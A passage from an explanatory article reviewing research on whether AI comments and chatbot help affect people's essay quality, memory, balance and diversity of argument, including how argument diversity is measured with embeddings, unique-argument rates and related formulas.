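With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays, and those who got it late wrote the worst. With 30 minutes, the order reversed. There is strong evidence that the effect of getting the chatbot early or late depended on how much time people had (p < 0.001). The evidence that early access did harm with 30 minutes is weaker, because none of the differences between the four 30-minute essay scores was statistically significant on its own. The clearest harm was to memory, as people who had the chatbot throughout the 30 minutes scored about a third lower on recall than those who had the same time but no chatbot.

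The reversal probably happens because early help saves time but also narrows what people go on to consider. A quick summary is valuable to someone who has only 10 minutes and can't read seven documents closely. With 30 minutes there is time for close reading, but people who started with the chatbot did less of it. While writing, people with continuous access looked at an average of 2.42 documents, compared with 3.63 for those without a chatbot. Zhi and colleagues also counted the valid arguments in each essay that the chatbot had not mentioned. With 30 minutes instead of 10, people working alone produced 2.10 more of these and people with late access 1.80 more, but people with early access produced only 0.28 more and people with continuous access 0.07 more. The early and late groups both had 20 minutes without the chatbot, so the difference between them seems to come from whether they did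 their own thinking first.

Late access also made essays more balanced when time was ample. The myside bias score was 3.42, significantly lower than the 4.41 for people without a chatbot. Continuous access lowered the score about as much, but partly because people wrote fewer arguments. An essay with only one argument can't score more than 1, however one-sided it is. Going by the averages in the table, people without a chatbot made about 4.8 arguments on their main side and 0.4 on the other, compared with about 4.3 and 0.9 with late access and 3.9 and 0.5 with continuous access. So late access added roughly half an opposing argument per essay, while continuous access mostly reduced the number of arguments on the main side.

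Some of the late group's revisions show how this happened. Of the 48 people in the group, 15 reduced their myside bias after the chatbot became available. Eight of those 15 had argued only against the offer, and they added an average of 2.22 arguments in favour that had also appeared in the chatbot's replies. One participant wrote an essay, asked the chatbot whether the city should accept the offer, and then added a passage about immediate financial relief.

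Late access is close to AI critique, since the writer had drafted most or all of the essay before using the model. But the chat was open-ended, and nobody had told the model to criticise. The largest share of the group, 31.3%, used the chatbot to seek confidence and reassurance, while 20.8% used it to organise the pros and cons. A model that had to object to the draft might have produced more balance. It might also have raised the essay score, which late access didn't do. Adding an opposing reason makes an essay fairer, but the writer still has to decide how much weight the reason deserves, which the scoring didn't measure.

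A columnist with ten minutes left before a deadline is in a different position. In the 10-minute version, late access began with just over three minutes left, and 38% of the group used it little or not at all. Writers probably need time to work after critique as well as before it. They may also struggle to tell which arrangement suits them, because participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly varied with the timing of access.

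### What habit adds

Each participant in that experiment wrote one essay. Forgetting what was in seven documents is a drawback for that essay, but it doesn't mean that the person's memory or judgement has got worse. Researchers also can't tell from one session how writers adapt to a critic, because any change would take several drafts to appear. After ten columns, the bus fare writer might reason better because she has learned to ask where the money will come from before she starts. Or she might depend more on the model and no longer check her figures, since it always flags the doubtful ones.

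Some benefits outlast the task in which people get help. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), a tool that added a planning stage raised the quality of AI-assisted essays by 0.29 standard deviations. On the next task, without the tool, the same people still scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't used it. However, a model scored the essays, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of human raters. One further task is also too few to show that people had formed a habit.

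Habit can also change the point at which people ask for help. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes an experiment in which more than 200 students trained at a game for three months. All of them received automatic tips, and a randomly chosen group could also ask to see the best next move. That group asked sparingly at first, but by the end asked every three or four moves. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, one of the researchers warns that such help can erode long-term skill even when learners know it harms them. If writers drift in the same way, someone who begins by asking for objections to finished drafts may end up consulting the model before she has a view. She would then face the drawbacks of early access that Zhi and colleagues found.

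Repeated feedback on writing has a longer record in education. *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (Karjus, Leoste and Õun, 2026) followed 283 Estonian students through 2,988 rounds of writing a reflective essay, getting AI feedback and assessing it. Students found the feedback helpful more often than not. About a tenth found it unhelpful, and this view became more common towards the end of the semester. The analysis is descriptive, so it can't show whether the students became better or worse at writing on their own.

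In an eight-week experiment described in PsyPost's *Students tend to rely on AI rather than learn from it*, 1,625 students in ten university courses reviewed learning materials made by their classmates. For the first four weeks, an AI system prompted all the students to improve weak reviews. For the next four, some students, chosen at random, no longer got the prompts. They wrote shorter, less relevant reviews that repeated more of their earlier comments, and giving them a checklist instead didn't help.

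Four weeks of prompts evidently hadn't taught these students to manage without them. We can't tell whether the prompts had made them worse, because every student had the AI during those weeks and there was no comparison group that had never used it. Their unaided reviews may have been as good as they would have been if they had never used the AI, or better.

The largest long trial includes that comparison, and its result is more favourable. Ferman, Lima and Riva (2020), in *Experimental Evidence on Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom*, studied about 19,000 final-year students at 178 public schools in Brazil. In 110 randomly chosen schools, students could submit five practice essays over the school year to an automated system for scores and feedback. In half of these schools, human graders also gave marks and comments. All the students then wrote argumentative essays without the system,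 including one in the national university entrance exam.

Students in the schools with the system scored about 0.095 standard deviations higher, which would put the average student ahead of about 54% of students in the other schools. The gain was almost the same with and without the human graders. It was largest for proposing a policy (0.14 to 0.16) and smaller for developing and supporting a point of view (0.04 to 0.06). The students did no better on a narrative essay, so what they learned may have been specific to the exam, which always requires a policy proposal.

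This is good evidence that months of automated feedback can leave people slightly better at writing arguments unaided. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the feedback itself, because the system also changed how students practised. They wrote about 1.5 more practice essays than the usual 4.9 elsewhere, and discussed roughly 35% more essays individually with their teachers. The system also predated chatbots. It measured features such as spelling and informal language, predicted a score and selected comments from a database, so it couldn't detect that a student's proposed policy had no source of funding. A current model can raise that objection, so a writer can learn more from it but can also leave more of the thinking to it. To find out which effect is larger, researchers could give some writers a model's critique for several months, have the rest write just as much without it, and then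 ask everyone to argue about an unfamiliar issue alone.

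## What diversity of argument means and how it is measured

AI critique could improve every writer's piece and still make the pieces more alike. To find out whether it does, researchers have to decide which differences count and then compare many texts.

### Five levels of difference

Suppose many residents write to the local paper about bus fares. Their pieces can differ in wording, stance, main argument, supporting reasons and order of presentation. Wording covers vocabulary, sentence length and tone. Order of presentation includes whether a piece opens with its main argument or builds up to it.

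Arguments can be similar in their wording, their reasons or their conclusions, and pieces that are alike in one of these can differ in another. "Free buses would help the people who most need to travel" and "Free buses would fail the people who most need to travel" are almost the same sentence, but they support opposite conclusions. "Abolishing fares would increase mobility among households without a vehicle" and "If you can't drive, a free bus gets you out of the house" share hardly any words but give the same reason.

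Two people can take the same stance with different goals. One may oppose free buses because she would rather the town ran more of them, and another because he wants private companies to run them. Both sides can also use the same fact. Full buses at rush hour may show how much people depend on them, or may be a reason not to attract more passengers. Two writers with the same reasons can also present them in a different order, one opening with her proposal and the other with a neighbour's missed hospital appointment.

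The claim that AI makes writing more alike means little unless we know whether the wording or the supporting reasons are converging. A newspaper's letters page becomes duller when only the wording converges, but readers still see the same arguments as before. They lose arguments when the supporting reasons converge, even if the prose stays varied.

### Narrower style, similar content

Writing style can become much less varied while most of the content stays the same. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts, most of them Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of research papers. The team scored each text's complexity on five features, including the richness of its vocabulary and the distance between grammatically linked words, and calculated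 how much the scores varied each month. The variation declined in all three kinds of writing after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The timing suggests but doesn't prove that ChatGPT contributed to the decline, and the evidence is weaker for the abstracts, where variation was already falling.

In a controlled test, Sourati and colleagues also had three models rephrase or polish 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. In most cases the rewritten texts varied less in complexity than the originals, and they reported a reduction of 21–50%. Yet 87% of the rewritten texts had an embedding similarity to their originals above 0.95.

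The evidence that content survived is weaker than that figure suggests, because texts can score above 0.95 and still differ in ways that matter to an argument. Four members of the team also compared 20 pairs of stories themselves and rated nearly all of them very similar in content, but edits that preserve a story's plot can still change an argument. For example, if a model changes "free buses may reduce traffic" to "free buses reduce traffic", it keeps the topic but makes the claim more certain.

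Changes in wording can also obscure a writer's politics. Classifiers that predicted the party of members of Congress from their speeches did worse after an AI model had rewritten the speeches, and more often labelled Republicans as Democrats. Readers may use similar cues to judge a writer's point of view. All this evidence concerns AI rewriting, however, and comes from GPT-3.5 and two other models of its era. A writer who gets only comments from AI still chooses her own words, so her style is less likely to change.

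### Average similarity

The most common measure of diversity is average embedding similarity, where a higher average means less diversity. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He used an early version, scoring each essay by its average similarity to every other essay on the same topic. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) applies the measure to open-ended answers in 13 languages. Answers by different people to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models and 0.857 for repeated answers from one model.

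The measure needs no human judgement, works on thousands of texts, and is good at detecting a claim repeated in slightly different words. In one example from *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026), "art can be assessed objectively" and "art can be evaluated objectively" score 0.997.

The main weakness of embeddings is that they often fail to separate opposing stances. *ArguAgent* (2026), a system that groups students for classroom debates, stopped using embeddings to sort answers by position because "Objects DO change shape" and "Objects DON'T change shape" came out as highly similar. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine embedding models scored the negation as closer to the original, and the ninth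 scored a tie. The models did better across many pairs of close paraphrases, scoring the paraphrase as closer about 77% of the time. But when the two sentences were only roughly equivalent, as two essays giving the same reason usually are, the negation came out closer about half the time.

Telling the model to attend to stance doesn't solve the problem. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, instructed three embedding models to find arguments for or against a given claim. With the best of the three, 39.7% of the results were about the right claim but on the wrong side. Extra training cut this to 2%, but the model then more often returned arguments about a different claim (on one test set, these rose from 5.6% to 12.9% of results).

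A low average similarity is also hard to interpret because it can reflect varied vocabulary as easily as varied arguments. *The One-Word Census* (2026) argues that diversity measures disagree because they mix form and content in this way. It instead counts exact matches between very short answers, a method that doesn't help with essays.

Heldring and Torres (2026), in *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis*, propose comparing the parts of an argument separately. A language model first splits each argument into premises and a conclusion. The similarity of two arguments is then

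σ × (shared premises ÷ all distinct premises) + (1 − σ) × (shared consequences ÷ all distinct consequences)

where the consequences are the statements that follow logically from each conclusion, and σ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the premises count. Suppose two essays for free buses give three reasons each and share two of them. They have four distinct reasons between them, so the premises score 2/4, and the identical conclusions score 1. If σ is 0.5, the similarity is 0.75. An essay against free buses that shares only one of its three reasons with the first essay scores 1/5 on premises and 0 on conclusions, which gives 0.1.

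This fixes the problem with stance, provided the language model splits the arguments correctly. But Heldring and Torres define an argument as a set of premises that logically guarantee the conclusion, every one of which is needed. Few opinion pieces fit that definition. Each of the bus writer's reasons gives some support for abolishing fares, but a reader could accept all of them and still disagree with her.

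### The share of unique arguments

The other common approach is to list the arguments in a set of texts, decide which ones match, and count how many have no match. This comes much closer to what people mean by diversity of argument, but the result depends heavily on how alike the researcher decides two arguments must be to match. When Padmakumar and He grouped the key points of essays that people had written without AI, the share they counted as distinct ranged from 98.2% under a strict definition of a match to 54.3% under a loose one.

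The share also depends on how many arguments there are, since a larger set gives each argument more chances to find a match. The formula in *Argument Collapse* (2026) by Kim, Chang and colleagues allows for this by asking what the share would be in samples of the same size. Suppose a set has n arguments, and one of them matches d of the others. In a random sample of m arguments that includes it, its chance of having no match is

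C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) ÷ C(n − 1, m − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The second term counts all the ways to pick the rest of the sample, and the first counts those that avoid every match. The *unique rate* is the average of this chance over all n arguments.

Suppose five residents write about bus fares. Three argue for abolishing them, one for free travel for teenagers only, and one for spending the money on cycle lanes. Each of the first three arguments matches two others, and the remaining two match none.

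- In samples of five, the sample is the whole set. The three matching arguments always meet a match and the other two never do, so the unique rate is 2/5, or 0.4.
- In samples of two, each of the three matching arguments is paired with one of four others, two of which don't match it. Its chance of being unique is 0.5. The rate is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) ÷ 5, or 0.7.

The arguments are the same in both calculations, so if one study reports a rate of 0.7 and another reports 0.4, the rates may differ only because the sample sizes do. Studies also define "unique" differently. Padmakumar and He divide the number of groups of matching points by the total number of points, which would give 3/5 here because the three matching arguments count as one group.

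The unique rate also does not measure how the matching arguments are distributed. If ten residents split evenly between two opposing arguments, nobody's argument is unique and the rate is 0, the same as if all ten had made the same argument.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) distinguish these cases in *What and Whose Knowledge?* with a measure from ecology. They treat two claims as the same if each implies the other, and work out each distinct claim's share p of the total. They calculate e^H, where H is the sum of −p ln p over all distinct claims. The result is the number of equally common claims that would give the same diversity. It is 2 for the evenly split residents, 1 for the unanimous ones and about 2.6 for the five in the worked example.

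Wright and colleagues collected answers from 27 models on 155 topics and found that, by this measure, diversity rose substantially over about three years of releases. Every model was still less diverse than the pages found by a web search, and larger models were less diverse than smaller ones.

### Argument Collapse

Kim and colleagues used the unique rate in the most detailed comparison so far of arguments by models and people. The human essays were 1,039 short pieces from 195 debates in the New York Times series Room for Debate and 448 longer replies from 61 debates in the forums of the magazine Boston Review. Five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7) wrote essays on the same questions. Another model extracted the main arguments and supporting reasons and judged which ones substantially overlapped. On a test set of 100 pairs of main arguments,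 its overlap judgments matched those of each of two human annotators 93% of the time.

In the New York Times debates, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the Boston Review, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%. On whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene but no longer pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued something similar. Among the others, one wrote about the religious meaning of purification and another about the futility of trying to control life's messiness.

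The gap is large, but Kim and colleagues' method probably widened it. They asked each model the same question several times and picked one representative argument, which left out any unusual answers, so the 3.4% measures how often the models' typical answers differ. The human writers were invited contributors, and editors who organise a debate presumably look for people who will disagree. Ordinary letter writers might repeat each other more. Training on the published debates doesn't seem to explain the gap. It was still wide (84.0% against 35.6%) in the six most recent Boston Review forums, which all appeared after Gemini's training data ended, though GPT and Claude may have been trained on most of them.

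In debates with two clear sides, the models' essays also took a strong stance less often than the human essays did (63.4% compared with 76.1%).

#### Asking for variety

Models give more varied answers when users ask for them. When Kim and colleagues had each model write a set of essays that differed as much as possible, the share of main arguments that were unique within the set ranged from 45% for GPT to 82% for Gemini. The same calculation for the human writers gave about 62%. The models' percentages measure how much each model repeats itself, so they can't be compared with the 3.4%, which measures how much different models repeat each other.

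The added variety only partly matched the variety in the human arguments. Each model covered about half of the distinct human main arguments, and all five together covered 73.9%. Together they made 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that just one person had made. On overcrowded national parks, one human writer proposed raising entrance fees to reduce crowding and pay for repairs, and no model did. All five models proposed putting preservation first through restricted access and reservations, which none of the four human writers had argued for. Some of the models' additions may still have been worth making, since four people can miss a good argument.

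#### Supporting reasons and order

Different main arguments come with different reasons, so Kim and colleagues compared reasons separately, using 16 New York Times debates in which at least three people and all five models had defended the same main argument. In these debates, 41.0% of people's supporting reasons were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. Asking the models for variety raised their share to 22.9%. Under a stricter definition, which matched only equivalent reasons, 94.9% of people's reasons and 60.6% of the models' were unique. People's reasons were more varied under both definitions, though the relative gap was smaller under the stricter one.

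People also gave specific cases or remedies more often, such as bicycle lanes physically separated from traffic, while the models more often appealed to general principles and unnamed "research". General reasons are easier to reuse, even by the other side. In 26 debates with two clear sides, model-written essays on opposite sides shared 12.7% of their reasons on average, compared with 6.5% for essays written by people.

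In another condition, each model received a human writer's main argument, tone and a short anonymous biography, and wrote an essay from that writer's perspective. This is the closest the study comes to AI critique, because the model works from a position a person has already chosen. When one model wrote for different people who shared a main argument, 18.4% of its reasons were unique, still less than half the human figure. If models draw on the same set of reasons when they act as critics, people who share a main argument and ask for more support will get many of the same suggestions.

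The models' essays tended to open with a claim, support it briefly and end with a proposal. In the New York Times debates, a paragraph of support led straight to a proposal 29.4% of the time in the models' essays and 12.3% of the time in people's. People more often followed one paragraph of support with another. These figures are less reliable than the rest, because even the human annotators assigned identical roles to only 54% of the paragraphs they checked.

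#### Which arguments evaluators prefer

Kim and colleagues also tested whether six automatic evaluators favour common arguments. These included models trained to predict which answers people will prefer, like the scoring models in preference training. All six favoured essays whose main argument someone else in the debate had also made. Among the human essays, this happened in 59% to 75% of debates, although the lowest figure, from an evaluator of creative writing, could have been due to chance. When a person and a model made an equivalent argument, five of the six evaluators preferred the model's essay in at least 89% of debates.

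No humans judged the essays in this test, and common arguments may be common partly because they are good. But if developers train models with scores like these, the models will learn to favour common arguments. A critic with the same preference might call the proposal to raise park entrance fees weak mainly because few people make it, though nobody has tested this.

#### What the study implies for AI critique

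The study compares models with people. Nobody in it received comments on a draft, so it can't show homogenization, a fall in diversity compared with what the same writers would have produced without AI. Writers who ask for critique already have their own main argument and reasons and can ignore the comments, so even a very repetitive critic might change little. Experiments on people who write with AI test for homogenization more directly.

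The study does suggest that different AI critics are likely to offer similar ideas when writers ask for them. If five residents each ask a different model what is missing from their pieces, they may well get the same suggestion. They might still benefit if all five had overlooked how the town would replace the lost fares.

### Variety and error

Diversity can fall without readers losing anything of value. Suppose five residents write in favour of free buses. All of them say that more people would ride, and each adds one reason that no one else gives. Five of the ten reasons are unique, so the unique rate is 0.5. One of the unique reasons is the false claim about collection costs. If a critic flags the claim and the writer cuts it, four of the remaining nine are unique and the rate falls to 0.44.

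Now suppose the critic misses the false claim but tells another writer that her reason is too anecdotal. Her reason is that night cleaners at the hospital spend an hour's wages a week on fares. This is true and nobody else mentioned it, but she cuts it, and the rate again falls to 0.44.

The measure gives the same result because it counts only matches between reasons, not whether they are true. The other measures don't account for accuracy either. Embedding similarity depends on how close texts are in meaning, the ecological measure on how common each claim is, and Heldring and Torres's formula on which premises and consequences two arguments share. On any measure that counts distinct claims, five writers who each invented a different statistic would look more diverse than five who all looked up the right one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they measured diversity, not quality or accuracy,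 so some of the 65.3% of human arguments that were unique may have been wrong.

A measure that combined diversity with an automatic quality score could discount arguments like the one about the cleaners' fares for being unusual. One of the six evaluators scored argument quality, and on the human essays it too favoured common arguments in 62% of debates, though it may have been right about many of them.

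A better method would be to compare drafts with revisions, list the reasons that disappeared, and have people check each one. This is slow but feasible for factual claims. Anyone who checks the town's budget should find the same figure for fare collection costs, so writers ought to converge on it. Other lost reasons are harder to classify. A writer might argue that free buses would make the town feel more like a community, then cut the point because a critic called it vague. People who disagree about free buses may also disagree about whether the writer should have kept it, and checking the budget can't settle that.

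## Whether writers who use AI come to argue alike

Most experiments that compare people writing with and without AI have used AI that supplies text. The few that tested AI comments on people's writing found smaller and less consistent effects.

### When the model supplies the text

Padmakumar and He ran an influential early experiment on argumentative essays. Some people wrote alone. Others wrote with continuations suggested by a base model, which had only learned to predict text, or by a related model that had also gone through preference training. Essays became more alike with the preference-trained model but not with the base model. The added similarity came mainly from the text the model contributed, while the sentences people wrote themselves did not become less varied.

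This is mildly encouraging for AI critique, where the writer writes all the sentences. But a comment can give her an idea to put into her own words, and shared ideas also make texts more alike. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which people wrote short stories themselves, some after seeing plot ideas from a model. Access to one plot idea raised the similarity of the stories by 10.7%, and access to five raised it by 8.9%.

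In an experiment in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 100 Americans each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked, and another model later labelled each essay as for, against or neutral. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among heavy users than among people without a model. This is a relative increase, so if 20% of the essays written without a model had been neutral, about 34% of heavy users' essays would have been neutral.

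Access to the model was assigned at random, but people chose how much to use it. The 27 heavy users let it write at least 40% of their essays. The other 28 let it write less, and 12 of them refused to let it write any. People with no strong view about money may be more willing to let a model write about it, so their essays might have been neutral anyway. The model is still a likely cause of the neutrality, since Kim and colleagues found that essays written entirely by models take strong stances less often than essays written by people. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as people who had written alone.

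The light users are more relevant to AI critique, because some of them asked only for information or for advice on their writing. Their essays resembled those of people without a model and seemed to vary about as widely. This comparison is based on a two-dimensional map of the essays' embeddings, which can distort distances. Light users may also have been people who would have written distinctive essays anyway. They did, however, support their arguments with expert opinion, which people without a model rarely did. Even modest use may therefore have changed the kind of support writers offered without much changing the overall meaning of their essays.

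### When a model applies the comments

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* also tested how models revise drafts written entirely by people. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students each drafted an opinion piece on self-driving cars, received comments from a human expert and revised the piece. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They tried five instructions, including to improve the essay generally, to make minimal edits and to correct only the grammar.

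The students' revisions changed the meaning of their essays slightly and in many different directions. The models made larger changes, nearly all in the same direction, and moved the essays into a region of the embedding map where no student's essay had been. This happened even when the models were told to correct only the grammar.

A shared shift in embeddings could reflect style more than argument, since the models changed the style even when making minimal edits, cutting the use of pronouns by 31–56% and using 40–87% more adjectives. But some of their edits changed the argument too. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because the perks did not outweigh the cons. A model that was supposed to correct the grammar removed "perhaps" and wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason and no longer supports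 the conclusion. The researchers describe the shared direction as support for self-driving cars, but they base this on examples like this one rather than a count of stances, so we don't know how many essays changed sides.

The students and the models revised the same drafts using the same comments, so the difference between their revisions must come from who did the revising. The students followed expert advice without their essays all moving the same way. A model's comments might not be as harmless, because an expert who reads each essay closely may give more varied advice than a model does. But the comparison does show the danger of approving a list of comments and then asking a model to apply them. If the bus fare writer and two hundred other people each did that, their pieces could converge even if every comment was different and sensible.

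### Questions, suggestions and rewriting

AI that only comments on people's writing can also make texts substantially more alike. Wan and Kalman cite an experiment by Chen and Chan on advertising copy, in which similarity rose by 60% when people used a model as a ghostwriter and by 32% when they used it to review their copy.

The form of the comments may also matter. *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2026) compared questions, suggestions and rewriting in two randomized experiments. In the first, 486 people in Britain had to think of a new use for a car's existing features, such as its cameras, sensors or lights. Each worked in one of five ways, and all the AI groups used GPT-4.1.

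- **Questions:** The person proposed an idea. The model then offered a relevant fact and asked how it might inspire a different version, and did the same with an analogy. Once the person had chosen a version, the model asked questions to help develop it.
- **Suggestions:** After the person proposed an idea, the model gave three alternatives, followed by three ways to develop the idea further. Each suggestion was 40 to 60 words long, and the person wrote the final version.
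- **Rewriting:** The person entered an idea of up to ten words. The model turned it into a fuller one, which the person could edit.
- **Open chat:** The person could use the model freely.
- **No AI:** The person developed and refined the idea alone.

Four people who had worked in a carmaker's innovation department rated the ideas for originality and usefulness. The researchers measured diversity by how far each idea's embedding was from the average embedding of the other ideas in its group, so a higher score means more varied ideas. Participants rated how much the idea felt like their own and how demanding the task was.

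| Group | Quality (1–7) | Diversity | Ownership (1–7) | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60.0 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58.3 |
| Rewriting | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 40.9 |
| Open chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50.0 |
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57.4 |

Rewriting produced the best but least varied ideas. It improved quality by 0.55 standard deviations over working alone, while questions improved it by 0.36. But ideas developed through questions were 0.76 standard deviations more varied than rewritten ones, and people felt more strongly that these ideas were their own. Neither suggestions nor open chat improved quality by a statistically significant amount.

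Maier and colleagues also measured how far each person's first and final ideas were from the group's average first idea. Ideas moved away from that average after questions (+0.07) and towards it after suggestions (−0.03) and rewriting (−0.09). So suggestions narrowed people's ideas slightly, even though people wrote the final versions themselves, but the group's final ideas were still nearly as varied as those of people without AI. The figure for rewriting is harder to interpret, because that group's first ideas were limited to ten words and were already further from the average.

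The researchers examined 20 conversations from each AI group, and these suggest why questions worked differently. In the rewriting group, 90% of people accepted the model's version without developing it. In the suggestions group, 25% added nothing and another 55% added only details that the model had already supplied. In the questions group, 60% added substantial details of their own and 40% went further to come up with a partly new idea. One person had proposed using car cameras for video calls. After the model mentioned that such cameras can work in low light and infrared, the person found a use for that fact and turned the idea into a system for detecting threats.

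The second experiment asked 640 people to invent a product for British university students that would sell for less than £40. This time every group's first ideas had the same 15-word limit, and 320 students rated the results. As in the first experiment, questions and one-step rewriting raised quality compared with no AI, by 0.49 and 0.50 standard deviations respectively, while suggestions made almost no difference.

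The findings on diversity held up less well. Ideas developed from suggestions were now far more varied than rewritten ones (by 1.04 standard deviations), but ideas developed through questions were only moderately more varied (by 0.39). Questions also led to less varied ideas than open chat did. The researchers added a form of rewriting that let people choose among the model's versions in two stages, and it produced ideas about as varied as those from questions.

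Both experiments therefore support the claim that one-step rewriting makes ideas more alike than questions do. They don't show that questions protect diversity better than suggestions, because the two tasks gave opposite results. Maier and colleagues propose that inventing a product required people to identify a genuine need, so they treated the suggestions as inspiration, whereas in the car task they may have adopted the suggestions as they were. This explanation is plausible, but Maier and colleagues offered it after seeing the results.

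### From product ideas to arguments

Writers arguing for views they already hold should be more resistant to a model's influence than the participants in these experiments, who had only just thought of their ideas and had little reason to care about them. Someone who has believed for years that buses should be free is unlikely to give up her main argument because a model suggests an alternative. Her supporting reasons are easier to change, since she can replace one and still defend the same conclusion.

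AI critique could also be narrower than the experiments suggest, because the model in them had instructions to push people towards novelty, with surprising facts and analogies from other fields. An ordinary critic looks for weaknesses instead. Drafts on the same side of an issue tend to share weaknesses, so many writers may end up answering the same objection.

In these experiments, the model also supplied facts and analogies with its questions, and the conversation had several steps, so what people added can't all be attributed to the question form. In the product experiment, the model was also instructed to be critical and point out ideas that were unclear or did not seem feasible. That makes this experiment a closer match for AI critique than its label suggests, and questions did less for diversity in it.

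The finding about how much people contributed seems most likely to carry over. People added more of their own when a comment left them something to work out, and the same should be true of someone answering an objection. It is much less certain how much this helps preserve diversity among arguments.

### Short comments on essays

Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, directly tested AI comments on essays. Each participant wrote an argumentative essay and a creative one, with about five minutes for each. One of the argumentative topics was what students should learn at school. Some participants wrote alone, and others had a single assistant, either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, which commented as they wrote. The researchers limited the comments to 50 words and told the models to offer suggestions instead of solutions.

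This is close to AI critique, except that the comments arrived while people were still writing, and people could also ask for help. One participant asked how to organise the benefits of following the news and received a categorised list of arguments.

To measure diversity, the researchers had a model extract three to five key points from each essay, then calculated the average embedding similarity between the points in essays on the same topic. The average was 0.735 for people writing alone and 0.748 for people with one assistant (p = 0.033). If we treat the difference between the score and 1 as a measure of diversity, one assistant reduced diversity from 0.265 to 0.252, or by about 5%. The effect is small, but it appeared after a few short comments on an essay that took five minutes.

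Several features of the study make the size of the effect uncertain. The averages combine argumentative and creative essays, so the effect on arguments alone could be larger or smaller. The group with one assistant included users of two different models. Essays might have converged more if everyone had used the same model, although Kim and colleagues' finding that different models make similar arguments suggests that the difference would be modest. Only 247 of the 419 people recruited passed the checks and wrote two usable essays. If the groups lost different kinds of people, the comparison is no longer fully randomized.

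People with one assistant also wrote better essays, scoring 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale than people writing alone. GPT-5.2 scored the essays and may favour those that follow the sort of advice it gives. But its ratings agreed fairly well with human ratings on a sample of 83 essays, so the improvement is probably real. On this evidence, writers with an assistant produce somewhat better essays, but the essays as a group are slightly less varied.

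### Who revises the text

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, studied an arrangement in which a person comments and a model revises, the reverse of AI critique. Each short story passed through six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different contributor handled each step. In some chains people did every step, and in others GPT-4 Turbo did. In the rest, people took one role and the model did everything else. The study included 333 people and 427 story versions.

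Stories from all-human chains were much more varied than those from all-AI chains, with average diversity scores of 0.53 and 0.19 respectively. When people reviewed the stories and the model revised them, the final score was 0.214, statistically indistinguishable from the all-AI result. The score was 0.401 when the roles were reversed.

This fits the results for the essays on self-driving cars. In both studies, texts stayed alike or became more alike when a model revised them in response to human comments, while people revising the same kind of text changed it in many different ways. This suggests the similarity of the texts depends more on who revises than on who comments. That is encouraging for AI critique, because the writer always does the revising.

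But the two arrangements differ in more than who reviews and who revises. Li and colleagues say that revisers seldom took up the reviewers' advice, which would explain why human reviewers had so little influence. A columnist who asks for objections may take a model's advice much more seriously than GPT-4 Turbo took a person's, and newer models may follow comments more closely. The human revisers were also working on a stranger's story and had been told to make it as creative as possible. They often cut or transformed parts of the plot, which authors may be less willing to do to their own work. Because no group of people revised the model's drafts using human comments, we can't tell whether the AI reviews limited the variety of changes that people made.

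Revision by people can also reduce diversity. In the all-human chains, the score fell by 0.11 between the draft and the second revision. Some of this loss may have been worthwhile. One draft had strayed from its prompt to describe a young man asleep on a bench. The next reviser returned to the prompt by turning the scene into an AI's first experience of consciousness, and readers' average creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75 out of 7. Human editors can therefore make texts more alike while improving them, so comparing writers who use AI critique with writers who get no comments may exaggerate how much of the effect is specific to AI.

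Diversity also depended on which step people did themselves. The final stories had a diversity score of 0.358 when a person wrote only the plan, and 0.278 when a person wrote only the draft, working from the model's plan. The drafts in these two groups had been about equally varied before the model revised them, so a person's plan apparently had a more lasting influence than a person's draft of the model's plan. The same may be true of argument. If so, a writer who chooses her main argument and reasons before she consults a model would keep more of what distinguishes her piece, even if she later accepts a lot of help with the text.

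### Using two critics

If one assistant makes essays more alike, a second might offset the effect. Kumar and colleagues gave a third group of writers both Claude and ChatGPT, each with a different role. For the argumentative essay, one assistant raised counterarguments and commented on persuasiveness and clarity, while the other focused on logic, evidence and organisation. The researchers assigned the roles at random.

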